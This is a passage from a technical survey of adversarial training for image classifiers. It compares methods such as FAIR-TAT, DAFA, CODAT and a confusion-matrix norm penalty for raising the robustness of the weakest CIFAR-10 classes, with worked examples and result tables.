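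These gains do not mean the networks are more robust overall, because training ignores every confusion with a cost of zero. An attacker who would accept any wrong answer can use those confusions instead. On CIFAR-10, the error on clean images also fell on some tasks, probably because the network had fewer confusions to guard against. It ranged from 25% to 32% across tasks, compared with 31.80% before.

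The method of Zhang and Evans works only for small networks and small budgets. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the idea to larger ones. In randomised smoothing, the classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and outputs the most frequent answer. If $p_A$ is the share of copies that receive this answer and $p_B$ is the share for the strongest rival, the prediction provably stays the same for any perturbation with a Euclidean length below

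$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big].$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. When only harmful confusions count, $p_B$ becomes the largest share among the harmful wrong classes. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 70% for cat, 20% for dog and 3% for truck, the ordinary radius is 0.34. If only the confusion with truck matters, the radius is 0.60.

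Xin and colleagues' training method enlarges this radius for images that the classifier gets right but not by a wide enough margin. For one serious confusion on CIFAR-10, it certified 92.4% of the images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 58.0% for the best method that treats all confusions alike. Accuracy stayed at about 67%. In a direct comparison at a smaller noise level, it certified a similar share of images to Zhang and Evans's method (93.5% against 92.4%) but was far more accurate (80.9% against 61.2%).

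They also tested it on photographs of skin lesions, weighting the error of calling a malignant lesion benign ten times as heavily as the reverse error. The classifier detected 41.3% of malignant lesions, up from 25.0% with the best method that weighted errors equally. This is a large improvement, but the classifier still missed more than half of them.

### Whether separating classes removes useful shared features

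Losses that separate similar classes seem to conflict with the finding of Wei and colleagues that the most robust networks rely on features shared between classes. If automobiles and trucks share wheels, pushing the two classes apart might make the network stop using wheels. Wei and colleagues also found that distillation, which lets a student network keep similar classes close, largely prevents the fall in CAS, their measure of shared features, late in training.

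As in the three-class model of Wei and colleagues, a feature that two classes share equally cancels out of the difference between their logits but still separates both from a class that lacks it. A loss that acts only on the difference between the automobile and truck logits therefore does not directly train the model to change features that the two classes share equally.

A loss that penalizes similarity between prototypes is riskier, because removing wheels from both would reduce the loss. The table below extends the earlier invented example and lists each prototype's weights for wheels, a curved roof and a cargo bed, in that order. The automobile image shows wheels and a curved roof, each with strength 1, and the truck image shows wheels and a cargo bed. The frog logit is zero. The last column gives the similarity between attribution vectors, which CAS is based on.

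| Network | Automobile weights | Truck weights | Cosine of prototypes | Lead over truck | Lead over frog | Similarity used in CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 2, 0 | 3, 0, 2 | 0.69 | 2 | 5 | 0.69 |
| Less weight on wheels | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 2 | 0.20 | 2 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Evidence against the rival | 3, 2, −2 | 3, −2, 2 | 0.06 | 4 | 5 | 0.69 |

Both changes separate the prototypes. Reducing the weight on wheels leaves automobile's lead over truck unchanged and weakens its lead over frog. Counting a cargo bed as evidence against automobile, and a curved roof as evidence against truck, separates the prototypes even further and keeps all the evidence from wheels. CAS falls only when the network puts less weight on wheels, so we could measure it to tell which change a separation loss had caused.

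The lead over truck is larger in the last row, but the weights that distinguish automobile from truck have doubled too. An attacker who can alter all three features still has to change each by 0.5 to reach the boundary, so the larger lead does not by itself make the network more robust. Making the network more robust on a confused pair requires the earlier layers to supply features that attacks cannot easily alter.

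The angle between two class prototypes also limits how much the classes can share. If two prototypes have length one and a cosine of $c$, their common part makes up a fraction $(1 + c)/2$ of their squared length. That fraction is 85% at a cosine of 0.69, 44% at −1/9 (the cosine when ten classes are spread evenly), and 39% at the −0.211 that Mei and colleagues set for confused pairs. Most of the reduction in room for shared features therefore comes from spreading all the classes evenly, and widening the angle between cat and dog further removes little more.

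Published results do not settle the question. Bai and colleagues drew the outputs for related classes together and gained 0.6 points under AutoAttack. Mei and colleagues pushed the prototypes of confused classes apart and gained 0.7 points over TRADES on ResNet-34. Each method also changed other parts of training, and those changes could explain gains this small.

A more direct test would train the same network using TRADES alone, with each of two additions, and with both. The first addition would require a lead over the most confused class, as in the study of handwritten letters. The second would apply a penalty whenever CAS fell below its value at the best checkpoint of a plain TRADES run. A fifth network would require the same lead for an equal number of randomly chosen pairs. The list of confused pairs should come from held-out training images and could be updated after each epoch, much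 as Jin and colleagues build each epoch's confusion matrix from the previous epoch's adversarial examples.

If both additions together gave higher accuracy under AutoAttack than the required lead alone, separation would be useful but would normally remove some of the network's shared features. If the required lead alone did as well and CAS stayed high, there would be no real conflict. If random pairs gave the same gain, the confusion pattern would have added nothing beyond a general requirement for larger leads.

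The robust confusion matrices would show whether errors had shifted to other classes. Mistaking fewer automobiles for trucks would be no improvement if the network mistook correspondingly more of them for ships and frogs.

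## Choosing which wrong class the training attack aims at

The attack in adversarial training is normally untargeted, but a designer can instead pick a wrong class as the target for each image, and so decide which confusions the network is trained on.

### Four rules applied to one image

In terms of the prototypes, an attack aimed at class $t$ moves the features along

$$\sum_{k \neq t} p_k\,(w_t - w_k),$$

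which is towards the target's prototype and away from every other class, in proportion to the probability each has.

The cat image from before has probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog, 0.07 for deer and 0.03 for truck. An untargeted attack puts two thirds of the weight on the wrong classes on dog. The least-likely rule targets truck, and the most-confusing rule targets dog. The fourth rule draws a class at random from the confusion matrix. If it uses the row for cats, it will usually draw dog. If it uses the column totals, it most often draws the class that other images in the dataset are most often mistaken for, which might be deer.

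The table shows the probabilities after one step of each attack, assuming that the prototypes have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and that the attacker moves the features by a distance of 1.

| Rule | Target | Cat | Dog | Deer | Truck | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Untargeted | None | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
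| Most confusing | Dog | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Least likely | Truck | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Drawn from column totals | Deer | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.65 |

The first two attacks succeed and the other two fail. Training then labels the attacked image "cat" and lowers each wrong logit in proportion to its probability. The downward push on the dog logit is 0.48 when the attack targets dog and 0.24 when it targets truck. With truck as the target, the network mostly learns to ignore truck-like changes to a cat, which were unlikely to cause a misclassification anyway.

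### Aiming at the most confusing class

*Bilateral Adversarial Training* combines a single-step attack aimed at the most confusing class with an altered label. Wang and Zhang used a single step partly for speed. They targeted the most confusing class partly to avoid label leaking and partly because the resulting attack is strong. A network trained on untargeted single-step attacks classified 55.8% of images correctly under an untargeted single-step attack, 55.4% when the attack aimed at the most confusing class, and 75.5% when it aimed at the least likely class.

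Wang and Zhang also doubted that training needs a strong multi-step attack. A network trained with two large PGD steps was almost as robust as one trained with seven small steps (50.5% against 51.2% under seven-step PGD). Adversarially trained networks had a much smaller loss gradient than ordinarily trained ones, with an average squared length of 3.8 compared with 395. They therefore looked for changes to both image and label that would make the loss flatter.

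Their label takes some probability from the true class and gives each wrong class a share that grows with $v_k = -\log p_k$:

$$t_k = \epsilon_y\,\frac{v_k - v_{\min} + \gamma}{\sum_{j \neq y}(v_j - v_{\min} + \gamma)}.$$

Here $v_{\min}$ belongs to the most confusing class, γ is a small number such as 0.01, and $\epsilon_y$ is the total amount moved. The method makes $\epsilon_y$ as large as possible while keeping the true class at least nine times as probable as any other. For the cat image, the label becomes 85.2% cat, 9.5% truck, 5.3% deer and 0.05% dog. The class least like a cat gets the largest share of the amount moved, which is the reverse of a label that expresses class similarity. This is meant to stop the network from giving probability to dog, the class the attack aims at.

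The table separates the effects of target and label on CIFAR-10. Uniform smoothing here moves half of the probability to the wrong classes.

| Attack in training | Label | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, untargeted | One-hot | 89.8% | 42.9% |
| One step, most confusing | One-hot | 89.9% | 43.4% |
| One step, untargeted | Uniformly smoothed | 89.1% | 49.0% |
| One step, most confusing | Uniformly smoothed | 91.1% | 53.3% |
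| One step, most confusing | Altered by the formula | 90.7% | 55.3% |
| Seven steps, untargeted | One-hot | 88.0% | 47.6% |
| Seven steps, untargeted | Altered by the formula | 86.8% | 53.2% |

Choosing the target adds half a point with one-hot labels and 4.3 points with smoothed ones. Changing the label adds more in every comparison.

With longer training and a training budget of 4/255, robust accuracy at the usual test budget of 8/255 rose to 66.9%, and it was still 61.4% after 1,000 PGD steps. Under AutoAttack, however, Croce and Hein measured only 26.9% for this network, compared with 44.0% for the standard network of Mądry and colleagues. Their PGD variant on cross-entropy left 69.6% of images correctly classified. With a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, the untargeted attack left 36.6%, and aiming it at nine classes in turn left 29.7%. Most of this drop therefore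 came from changing the loss rather than from targeting particular classes.

Flattened probabilities may be part of the explanation. When the wrong classes are about equally probable, an untargeted cross-entropy attack pulls the image towards all of them at once and makes little progress towards any. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) describes this problem for attacks on networks trained with a high softmax temperature, which resisted untargeted PGD but not targeted attacks. It also notes that some attacks called untargeted actually aim at the highest-scoring wrong class. Those attacks would not have the same difficulty.

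### Drawing targets from the confusion matrix

*FAIR-TAT* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2024) chooses targets to make a network's robustness more equal across classes. It draws each image's target at random, giving higher probability to classes that the network wrongly predicts more often. These probabilities use each class's total errors across all true classes, so an automobile image has the same distribution of targets as a deer image, except that each image's true class is excluded. Medi and colleagues found that cat is the most common wrong prediction on CIFAR-10, so the attack will push many images in that dataset towards cat.

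Targeted attacks are weaker than untargeted ones at the same budget, so FAIR-TAT adjusts the budget for each source class $k$:

$$\epsilon_k = (\lambda_1 + r_k)\,\epsilon,$$

where $r_k$ is the class's current robust accuracy. If $\lambda_1$ were 0.5, a class with 25% robust accuracy would train at 6/255 and one with 70% at 9.6/255.

The supplement (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2025) gives AutoAttack results for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. "Fair averaging" averages the network's weights in a way that takes the weaker classes into account.

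| Training | All classes | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45.7% | 15.4% |
| FAIR-TAT | 45.0% | 18.7% |
| Standard, fair averaging | 47.4% | 19.3% |
| FAIR-TAT, fair averaging | 47.0% | 24.8% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 18.7% |
| FAIR-TAT with TRADES | 48.6% | 20.8% |

FAIR-TAT raises worst-class accuracy by 2 to 5.5 points and lowers average accuracy by about one point or less. The 24.8% worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack needs some caution, because the same method scored 24.6% under PGD, which should be the easier test. FAIR-TAT also does not help in every setup. Adding it to a method that trains on milder adversarial examples, with fair averaging, lowered average accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.4% to 44.3% and did not improve worst-class accuracy.

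Most of the benefit does not seem to come from the confusion matrix. Medi, Jung and Keuper also trained networks with targets drawn uniformly from the wrong classes, with these results under PGD:

| Budget in training | Targets | Clean | PGD, all classes | PGD, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 84.0% | 45.6% | 16.9% |
| Fixed | Uniform | 87.3% | 43.6% | 19.0% |
| Fixed | Confusion matrix | 87.3% | 43.5% | 17.7% |
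| Set per class | Uniform | 85.0% | 46.2% | 18.4% |
| Set per class | Confusion matrix | 85.5% | 46.6% | 19.7% |

Using the confusion matrix to choose targets raised worst-class accuracy by 1.3 points when budgets varied by class and lowered it by 1.3 points when they were fixed. The standard deviations for the worst class run from 0.9 to 2.7 points, so neither difference is convincing. Using random targets had a clearer effect. With a fixed budget, it raised clean accuracy by 3.3 points and lowered average robust accuracy by 2 points, as one would expect from training on weaker attacks.

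### Evening out the wrong classes

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022) made a similar observation in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, but took the opposite approach. They noticed that attacks break some source classes in fewer steps than others and push images disproportionately into a few wrong classes, which tended to be the least robust. They suspected that both imbalances contribute to unequal robustness, so they tried to remove them.

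For the first, they run untargeted PGD for up to ten steps but stop as soon as the network misclassifies the image. An image that is easy to attack therefore receives a smaller perturbation. The method keeps two versions of each image, the last one that the network still classified correctly ($x_c$) and the first one that it got wrong ($x_a$). With $U$ for equal probabilities over all classes, the loss is

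$$L\big(f(x_c), y\big) + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\|p(x_a)\big) + \alpha\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\|p(x_c)) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\|p(x_a))\big].$$

The terms with weight α are meant to even out the wrong classes. They influence the attack only indirectly, by training the network to spread its probabilities near a boundary. The hope is that later attacks will then not favour any one wrong class.

For $x_c$, this amounts to uniform label smoothing. With ten classes and α = 0.25, cross-entropy plus the new term has the same gradient, up to a constant factor, as cross-entropy with a label of 82% cat and 2% for each other class. The method does not require a confusion matrix.

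Sun and colleagues report an improvement of 5 to 10 points on the worst class. Their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, converted here from error rates to accuracies, are:

| Training | Clean, all | Clean, worst class | 20-step PGD, all | 20-step PGD, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.6% | 68.6% | 47.1% | 18.8% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.2% | 63.7% | 52.6% | 26.2% |
| Balance Adversarial Training | 87.1% | 74.1% | 55.5% | 29.7% |

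Worst-class accuracy under PGD is 10.9 points higher than with standard training, but only 3.5 points higher than with TRADES. Stopping the attack early mattered more than the α terms, which even out the classes. Worst-class robust accuracy was 26.1% without the α terms and 22.3% when the main loss used full-length attacks instead of stopping early.

Medi and colleagues retested the method with TRADES and did not reproduce the gain in robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, its worst class scored 18.7%, the same as with TRADES alone, and its average was 45.9%, compared with 49.8% for TRADES alone. It also scored lower than TRADES under PGD, so flat probabilities weakening the attack can't fully explain the discrepancy. Perhaps the training settings differed. The method did keep its advantage on clean images, where its worst class scored 73.4%, compared with 64.7% for TRADES.

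### Few targets or many

Aiming at the most confusing class makes each attack strong, but it can miss a closer boundary with another class. In the earlier example with invented gradients, an attack within the standard budget could make the network classify the cat image as a deer but not as a dog. An attack that always aimed at dog would fail on this image, so the network would not be trained on the deer boundary, which most needs to move.

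Spreading the targets covers such boundaries, but it makes many of the training attacks easy. An ImageNet comparison by Wang and Zhang gives some idea of the effect. They compared their ResNet-152, trained with two-step attacks on the most confusing class, with another group's network of the same depth, trained with 30-step attacks on random targets. Under a 100-step attack on random targets, the other network was much more accurate, at 41.7% compared with 26.6%. Under an untargeted attack of the same length, the two were about equal, at 7.3% and 7.4%. Training on random targets had therefore improved robustness mainly against an attack that a sensible attacker would not choose, and the other group had used about ten times the computing resources.

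An experiment by Sun and colleagues also suggests that distant classes matter little to the weakest ones. When they removed automobile, frog, ship and truck from CIFAR-10 and retrained with standard adversarial training, robust accuracy on the worst class rose only from 18.8% to 19.5%. Removing bird, cat, deer and dog instead raised the figure for the worst remaining class to 50.7%. Part of that increase is automatic because this removes the weakest classes themselves. The first result is therefore more informative, and it gives little support for aiming a large share of the training attacks at distant classes, such as pushing cats towards trucks.

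A designer could avoid choosing a target by attacking every wrong class and training on the most damaging result. With ten classes and ten steps per attack, that takes 90 gradient computations per image instead of ten. If the weight update counts as one more, each training step takes about eight times as much computation, or about 90 times as much with 100 classes. Drawing one random target per image takes no more computation than an untargeted attack with the same number of steps. Over 200 epochs, a uniform draw would select each wrong class about 22 times for each CIFAR-10 image.

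A full search over the wrong classes would probably find few extra errors to train on. When Croce and Hein replaced five restarts of an untargeted attack with nine targeted ones, robust accuracy fell from 46.0% to 44.3% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, and from 54.0% to 53.1% for TRADES. Untargeted attacks with a suitable loss had already found nearly all the possible errors.

A small test on ImageNet suggests the same. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) tests whether attacks that see only a network's outputs succeed more often if they commit to one wrong class. On two adversarially trained networks, with 50 images, committing to a target made no significant difference. Most images were either misclassified within 100 iterations or still classified correctly when the attack ended. On the larger network, 21 or 22 images withstood the attack, and they were nearly the same images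 however the attack chose its target.

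## Raising the robustness of the weakest classes

Balance Adversarial Training (Sun et al.) and FAIR-TAT are meant to make the weakest classes more robust by changing the attack's strength or target. Other methods change each class's weight in the loss or give each class its own perturbation budget. Methods that use class confusion also require choosing which classes should lose some accuracy.

### Unequal robustness on balanced data

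In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that adversarial training protects some CIFAR-10 classes much better than others, even though every class has the same number of images. They trained one PreActResNet-18 on clean images and another with the standard adversarial recipe. The table converts their error rates to accuracies.

| Class | Clean images, ordinary training | Clean images, adversarial training | Under PGD, adversarial training |
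|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Automobile | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

Adversarial training widened the accuracy gap between cats and automobiles on clean images from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points. Under attack, the adversarially trained network had a gap of 48.4 points. The ordinarily trained network had no gap under attack because it misclassified every attacked image.

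Some of the wider gap between classes on clean images reflects a general rise in errors. The error rate for cats tripled, from 11.3% to 34.8%, but the rate for automobiles rose by a slightly larger factor, from 1.8% to 6.1%. Xu and colleagues considered this explanation and constructed a case in which adversarial training widens the gap while hardly changing the average error.

Their case has two normally distributed classes, one more spread out than the other. In one dimension, suppose the hard class is centred at 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and the easy class at −3 with a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary on clean data, at −0.78, misclassifies 3.0% of the hard class and 1.3% of the easy one. An attacker who can shift every point by 1 in effect moves the centres to 2 and −2. The best boundary against this attacker is at −0.34, closer to the hard class. On clean data, that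 boundary misclassifies 4.7% of the hard class and 0.4% of the easy one. The average error rises by less than half a percentage point, but the gap between the classes more than doubles.

Across 17 CIFAR-10 models, *GF-Score* reports that the more robust models tend to have a larger gap in robustness between their strongest and weakest classes. It measures robustness by a guaranteed lower limit on the perturbation needed to change a model's prediction, computed from the model's confidence. If all ten class scores rose by the same factor, the gap would grow by that factor too, so the correlation does not prove that better defences help the weak classes proportionally less.

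### Why similar neighbours make a class weak

In the model of Xu and colleagues, a class is hard because its images vary a lot. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue in *DAFA* that a class's distance from other classes matters more. They trained one network on cats and four other animals, and another on the same cat images and four kinds of vehicle. Cat was the least robust of the five classes in the first network and the most robust in the second. Since the cat images were the same, their variety cannot explain the change.

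The result partly depends on how cat ranks against the other classes. In the second task, the four vehicle classes resemble one another and cat does not resemble them, so the vehicles may have become harder as cat became easier. In a better-controlled experiment, the researchers trained two-class networks on birds and either deer, horses or trucks. These three classes were about equally easy to tell from each other. The network classified birds more accurately, and the accuracy gap between the two classes was smaller, when the other class was farther from birds in the network's features.

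The same is true in the one-dimensional example. With the robust boundary at −0.34, the attacker causes errors on 12.1% of the hard class and 4.8% of the easy one. If each centre were one unit farther from zero, these rates would fall to 3.0% and 1.3% with the best robust boundary. Lee and colleagues prove the general result for two classes of this kind.

They also compared all ten CIFAR-10 classes in networks trained with TRADES. Classes that were, on average, closer to the others had lower robust accuracy, but variety within a class showed no clear relation to it. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) likewise attributes the gap between classes partly to features that some classes share with others. It also tried giving weak classes more weight in the loss, but overall accuracy or robustness fell.

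### Changing the weight and the budget of a class

Xu and colleagues tested two ways of strengthening a class. For deer only, they first gave more weight to the loss term that penalises a change of prediction under attack. Fewer of the correctly classified deer images then changed class under attack, but the network misclassified more clean deer images. Raising the training budget for deer worked better because it improved robustness without this drop in clean accuracy.

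The full method, Fair Robust Learning (FRL), raises a class's weight, its budget or both whenever that class's error exceeds the average by more than a set margin. Compared with standard adversarial training, the strongest combination increased worst-class accuracy under PGD from 17.3% to 30.5% and average accuracy from 43.6% to 47.3%. But TRADES averaged 50.7%, with 22.4% for its worst class, so FRL raised the average only against the weaker baseline.

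FRL accounts for how weak a class is but not for which classes it is confused with. When FRL raises the weight of the cat class, it lowers the weights of automobile and dog according to their own accuracy, even though the model misclassifies few cat images as automobiles.

### DAFA: taking weight from the neighbours

DAFA (distance-aware fair adversarial training) improves weak classes more at the expense of similar classes than of dissimilar ones. It first trains normally for 70 epochs and records the network's probabilities for attacked training images. It then measures the similarity of class $i$ to class $j$ by $p_i(j)$, the average probability that the network assigns to class $j$ for attacked images of class $i$. These averages form a soft version of the robust confusion matrix.

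DAFA then compares every pair of classes. The class with the lower $p_i(i)$ counts as the harder one, $h$, and takes weight from the easier one, $e$:

$$W_h \leftarrow W_h + \lambda\, p_h(e)\, p_e(e), \qquad W_e \leftarrow W_e - \lambda\, p_h(e)\, p_e(e).$$

All weights start at 1, and λ is 1 for CIFAR-10. More weight moves from the easier class to the harder one when the harder class is often confused with the easier one and the easier one is robust enough to lose it. Since one class gains exactly what the other loses, the average weight stays at 1.

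The three-class confusion matrix from earlier can stand in for the average probabilities. The model mistakes a share of 0.48 of attacked cats for dogs, and its robust accuracy on dogs is 0.65. Cat is the harder of the two classes, so it takes 0.48 × 0.65 = 0.31 from dog. Cat takes only 0.12 × 0.80 = 0.10 from truck, and dog takes 0.04 from truck.

| Class | Robust accuracy | Final weight | Training budget |
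|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.40 | 1.41 | 11.3/255 |
| Dog | 0.65 | 0.73 | 5.8/255 |
| Truck | 0.80 | 0.86 | 6.9/255 |

Dog ends up with less weight than truck, although truck is the more robust class. For the rest of training, DAFA multiplies both the clean cross-entropy of each image and its perturbation budget by the weight of its class:

$$W_y\, L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le W_y \epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x+\delta)\big).$$

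A larger perturbation budget for cats than for dogs requires the network to classify a wider region around each cat image as cat, which pushes the decision boundary towards the dogs.

The next table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues measured robust accuracy with Adaptive Auto Attack, a strong test comparable to AutoAttack. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the mean robust accuracy of the nine classes other than the worst. WAT is an earlier method that weights whole classes by their error on held-out images.

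| Training | All classes | Worst class | Other nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.8% | 21.3% | 53.0% |
| With FRL | 44.7% | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| With WAT | 46.3% | 28.6% | 48.3% |
| With DAFA, budgets only | 49.5% | 23.6% | 52.4% |
| With DAFA, loss weights only | 49.4% | 28.1% | 51.8% |
| With DAFA, both | 49.1% | 30.5% | 51.1% |

DAFA shifted robustness between classes without raising the average, and it lost less for each point gained than the other methods. The worst class gained 9.2 points and the other nine lost about 1.9 each, so the total loss was nearly twice the gain. When the researchers also averaged the network's weights during training, the gain and the losses were almost equal, with the worst class rising from 22.2% to 30.0% while the average stayed at 50.6%.

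The budget rule can hurt the weakest class. Under the standard recipe, which trains only on attacked images, DAFA's budgets alone lowered worst-class robust accuracy from 18.3% to 15.2% and worst-class accuracy on clean images from 64.6% to 54.9%. The loss weights alone raised worst-class robust accuracy to 25.5%. Lee and colleagues suggest that when every cat image used in training has been moved far from its clean original, the model can assign the region around the clean cats to other classes. TRADES also trains on clean images, which protects that region. Consistent with this explanation, the budgets helped again, by about two points, when training used random points between each clean image and its attacked version.

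It is less certain that DAFA works because it singles out similar classes. In one variant, the researchers replaced the average probabilities with cosines between the classes' average features. They note that these cosines vary little, so all pairs of classes would look about equally similar. Worst-class accuracy was still 29.6%, less than one standard deviation below the original. A run that kept the size of each transfer but shuffled which easier class it was taken from would show how much class similarity matters.

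### Weighting whole classes by their loss

Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, offer a useful comparison, because their method ignores where errors go. Class Optimal Distribution Adversarial Training, or CODAT (some later work calls it CODA), trains against the worst mixture of classes within a set distance η of an even mixture. The mathematics has a simple solution. If $R_k$ is the average loss of class $k$ under attack, and $\bar R$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of these losses over the $K$ classes, the weight of each class is

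$$w_k = \frac{1}{K}\left[1 + \sqrt{\eta}\;\frac{R_k - \bar R}{s}\right],$$

and the training loss becomes $\bar R + \sqrt{\eta}\, s$. The network therefore lowers the average loss and the spread between classes together.

If cat, dog and truck have losses of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.4, then with η = 0.3, the value used for the smaller network, their weights are 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11. Compared with equal weighting, cat's extra weight comes entirely from truck and dog's weight stays at one third, whereas DAFA's rule takes more from dog.

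The formula can also give negative weights. With η = 0.8, used for the larger network, a class whose loss is more than 1.12 standard deviations below the mean gets a negative weight, so a training step would push the network toward doing worse on that class.

These are the AutoAttack results for CIFAR-10:

| Network and training | All classes | Worst class | Other nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|
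| ResNet-18, standard | 47.0% | 18.8% | 50.1% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 49.5% | 24.5% | 52.3% |
| ResNet-18, CODAT | 46.6% | 32.3% | 48.2% |
| WideResNet-34-10, standard | 47.5% | 22.3% | 50.3% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 52.2% | 27.7% | 54.9% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CODAT | 50.2% | 33.4% | 52.0% |

CODAT builds on the standard training recipe. On the smaller network, it made the worst class more robust but the other classes less so, and the average fell slightly. On the larger network, the other nine classes improved too, and the average was 2.7 points higher than with standard training, though still below that of TRADES. The average fell further on STL-10, from 33.9% to 29.5%, while worst-class accuracy rose from 5.8% to 13.3%.

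DAFA and CODAT reach similar worst-class accuracies on a ResNet-18 (30.5% and 32.3%). The studies used different attacks and baselines, so these figures do not show which rule is better.

### Shrinking the confusion matrix as a whole

Jin and colleagues start from the worst-class error. In a confusion matrix whose rows are the true classes, the error of a class is the sum of the off-diagonal entries in its row, and the worst-class error is the largest of these sums.

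They then derive a limit on the worst-class error for new images. Write $E$ for the confusion matrix on attacked training images, with its diagonal set to zero. The limit has the form

$$\text{worst-class error} \;\le\; \nu\,\|E\|_2 + R.$$

The spectral norm $\|E\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The constant ν converts this norm into a row sum. The remainder $R$ shrinks as the smallest class gets more training images and grows with the size of the network's weights. The derivation is PAC-Bayesian, meaning it bounds the difference between training and test errors based on how well the network would tolerate small random changes to its weights.

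The table compares four invented matrices for three classes. In each, the off-diagonal entries add up to 0.6, so the average error is 20%.

| Errors | Worst-class error | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|
| Classes 1 and 2 mistaken for each other, 0.3 each way | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Every off-diagonal entry 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Each class mistaken only for the next, 0.2 each | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Classes 1 and 2 both mistaken for class 3, 0.3 each | 0.3 | 0.42 |

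Spreading the errors of one confused pair evenly over the matrix lowers the norm from 0.3 to 0.2. In the third row, each class sends all its errors to a single other class and the norm is still 0.2, so the reduction comes from dividing the errors evenly between classes. Ten classes in five pairs, each confused at a rate of 0.3, would have the same norm as ten classes that each spread an error of 0.3 over all the others. In the last row, the norm is higher because one class absorbs all the errors, as cat tends to do in CIFAR-10. Lowering the norm therefore discourages weak classes and classes that absorb errors, but not confused pairs as such.

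The limit gives no usable number for a real network, because $R$ includes an unspecified constant factor. The value of ν is also uncertain, and for ten classes it could be as high as 3, which happens when one class has all the errors, spread evenly over the other nine. In a million random ten-class matrices, Jin and colleagues never found a ratio of worst-class error to norm above 1.16, but random matrices have no consistently weak class. In the three-class example with cats, dogs and trucks, the worst-class error is 0.60 and the norm is 0.50, a ratio of 1.20.

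### Making the norm trainable

A confusion matrix counts errors, and a tiny change to the network's weights usually leaves these counts unchanged, so their gradient is useless for training. Jin and colleagues therefore train with a smooth penalty instead. Once per epoch, they compute how fast the matrix's spectral norm would rise with each entry. For the entry in row $i$ and column $j$, this rate is $u_i v_j$, where $u$ and $v$ are the matrix's leading singular vectors, meaning that the matrix stretches $v$ the most and maps it to the direction of $u$. In each batch, they then replace the count in each cell with a smooth measure of how far the network's outputs for the images in that cell are from the correct label. The penalty is the sum of these measures, each multiplied by its cell's rate.

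In the three-class example, the rate is 0.96 for cats mistaken for dogs, 0.24 for cats mistaken for trucks, 0.12 for trucks mistaken for dogs, and below 0.02 for the other three errors. Training therefore puts a lot of weight on preventing cats from being classified as dogs and almost none on preventing the reverse, although 30% of attacked dogs are classified as cats. As in DAFA, most of the harm falls on the dog class, but here the weight depends on both the true class and the specific mistake.

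The method can fine-tune an existing network in two epochs or train one from scratch. The next table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack before and after fine-tuning, except in the last row, which compares networks trained from scratch with plain TRADES and with the new method.

| Network | All classes | Worst class | Other nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 52.5% → 53.5% | 23.2% → 36.3% | 55.8% → 55.4% |
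| The same, with adversarial weight perturbation | 56.2% → 54.7% | 25.8% → 37.0% | 59.6% → 56.6% |
| WideResNet-70-16, a million synthetic images | 63.3% → 63.0% | 35.1% → 38.6% | 66.5% → 65.7% |
| PreActResNet-18, trained from the start | 49.1% → 49.9% | 20.7% → 33.8% | 52.2% → 51.7% |

The average rose in the two comparisons with plain TRADES and fell for the two stronger starting networks. The other nine classes lost some robustness on average in every row. In the first row, the worst class gained 13.1 points while the others lost less than half a point each. This is a far better trade-off than DAFA's, but part of the gain may come from the fine-tuning itself. Jin and colleagues did not report results for a network fine-tuned for two epochs without the penalty.

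The benefit is also sensitive to the penalty's strength. On the PreActResNet-18, worst-class accuracy was 24.4% at a strength of 0.2, 33.8% at 0.3 and 30.1% at 0.4. The method builds on TRADES, but the zero-strength run in this series has the scores of standard adversarial training, which makes the penalty's effect look larger than it is.

Its lead over other recent methods is small. FAAL, which recomputes the weights of whole classes for every batch, reached 33.7% on the worst class with the same network, compared with 33.8%. These results are indistinguishable because an accuracy near 33% has a standard error of about 1.5 points with 1,000 test images per class. FAAL's average was 49.1%, 0.8 points lower.

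Worst-class figures are even less reliable for datasets with many classes. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so DAFA's improvement there from 1.3% to 2.3% amounts to one more correctly classified image.

### When the weakest class in training is not the weakest in testing

Methods that weight classes by their training errors assume that the class with the most errors in training will also have the most in testing. The AutoAttack results of Jin and colleagues, mentioned earlier, contradict this assumption. Such methods may therefore take weight from the class that is weakest on new images.

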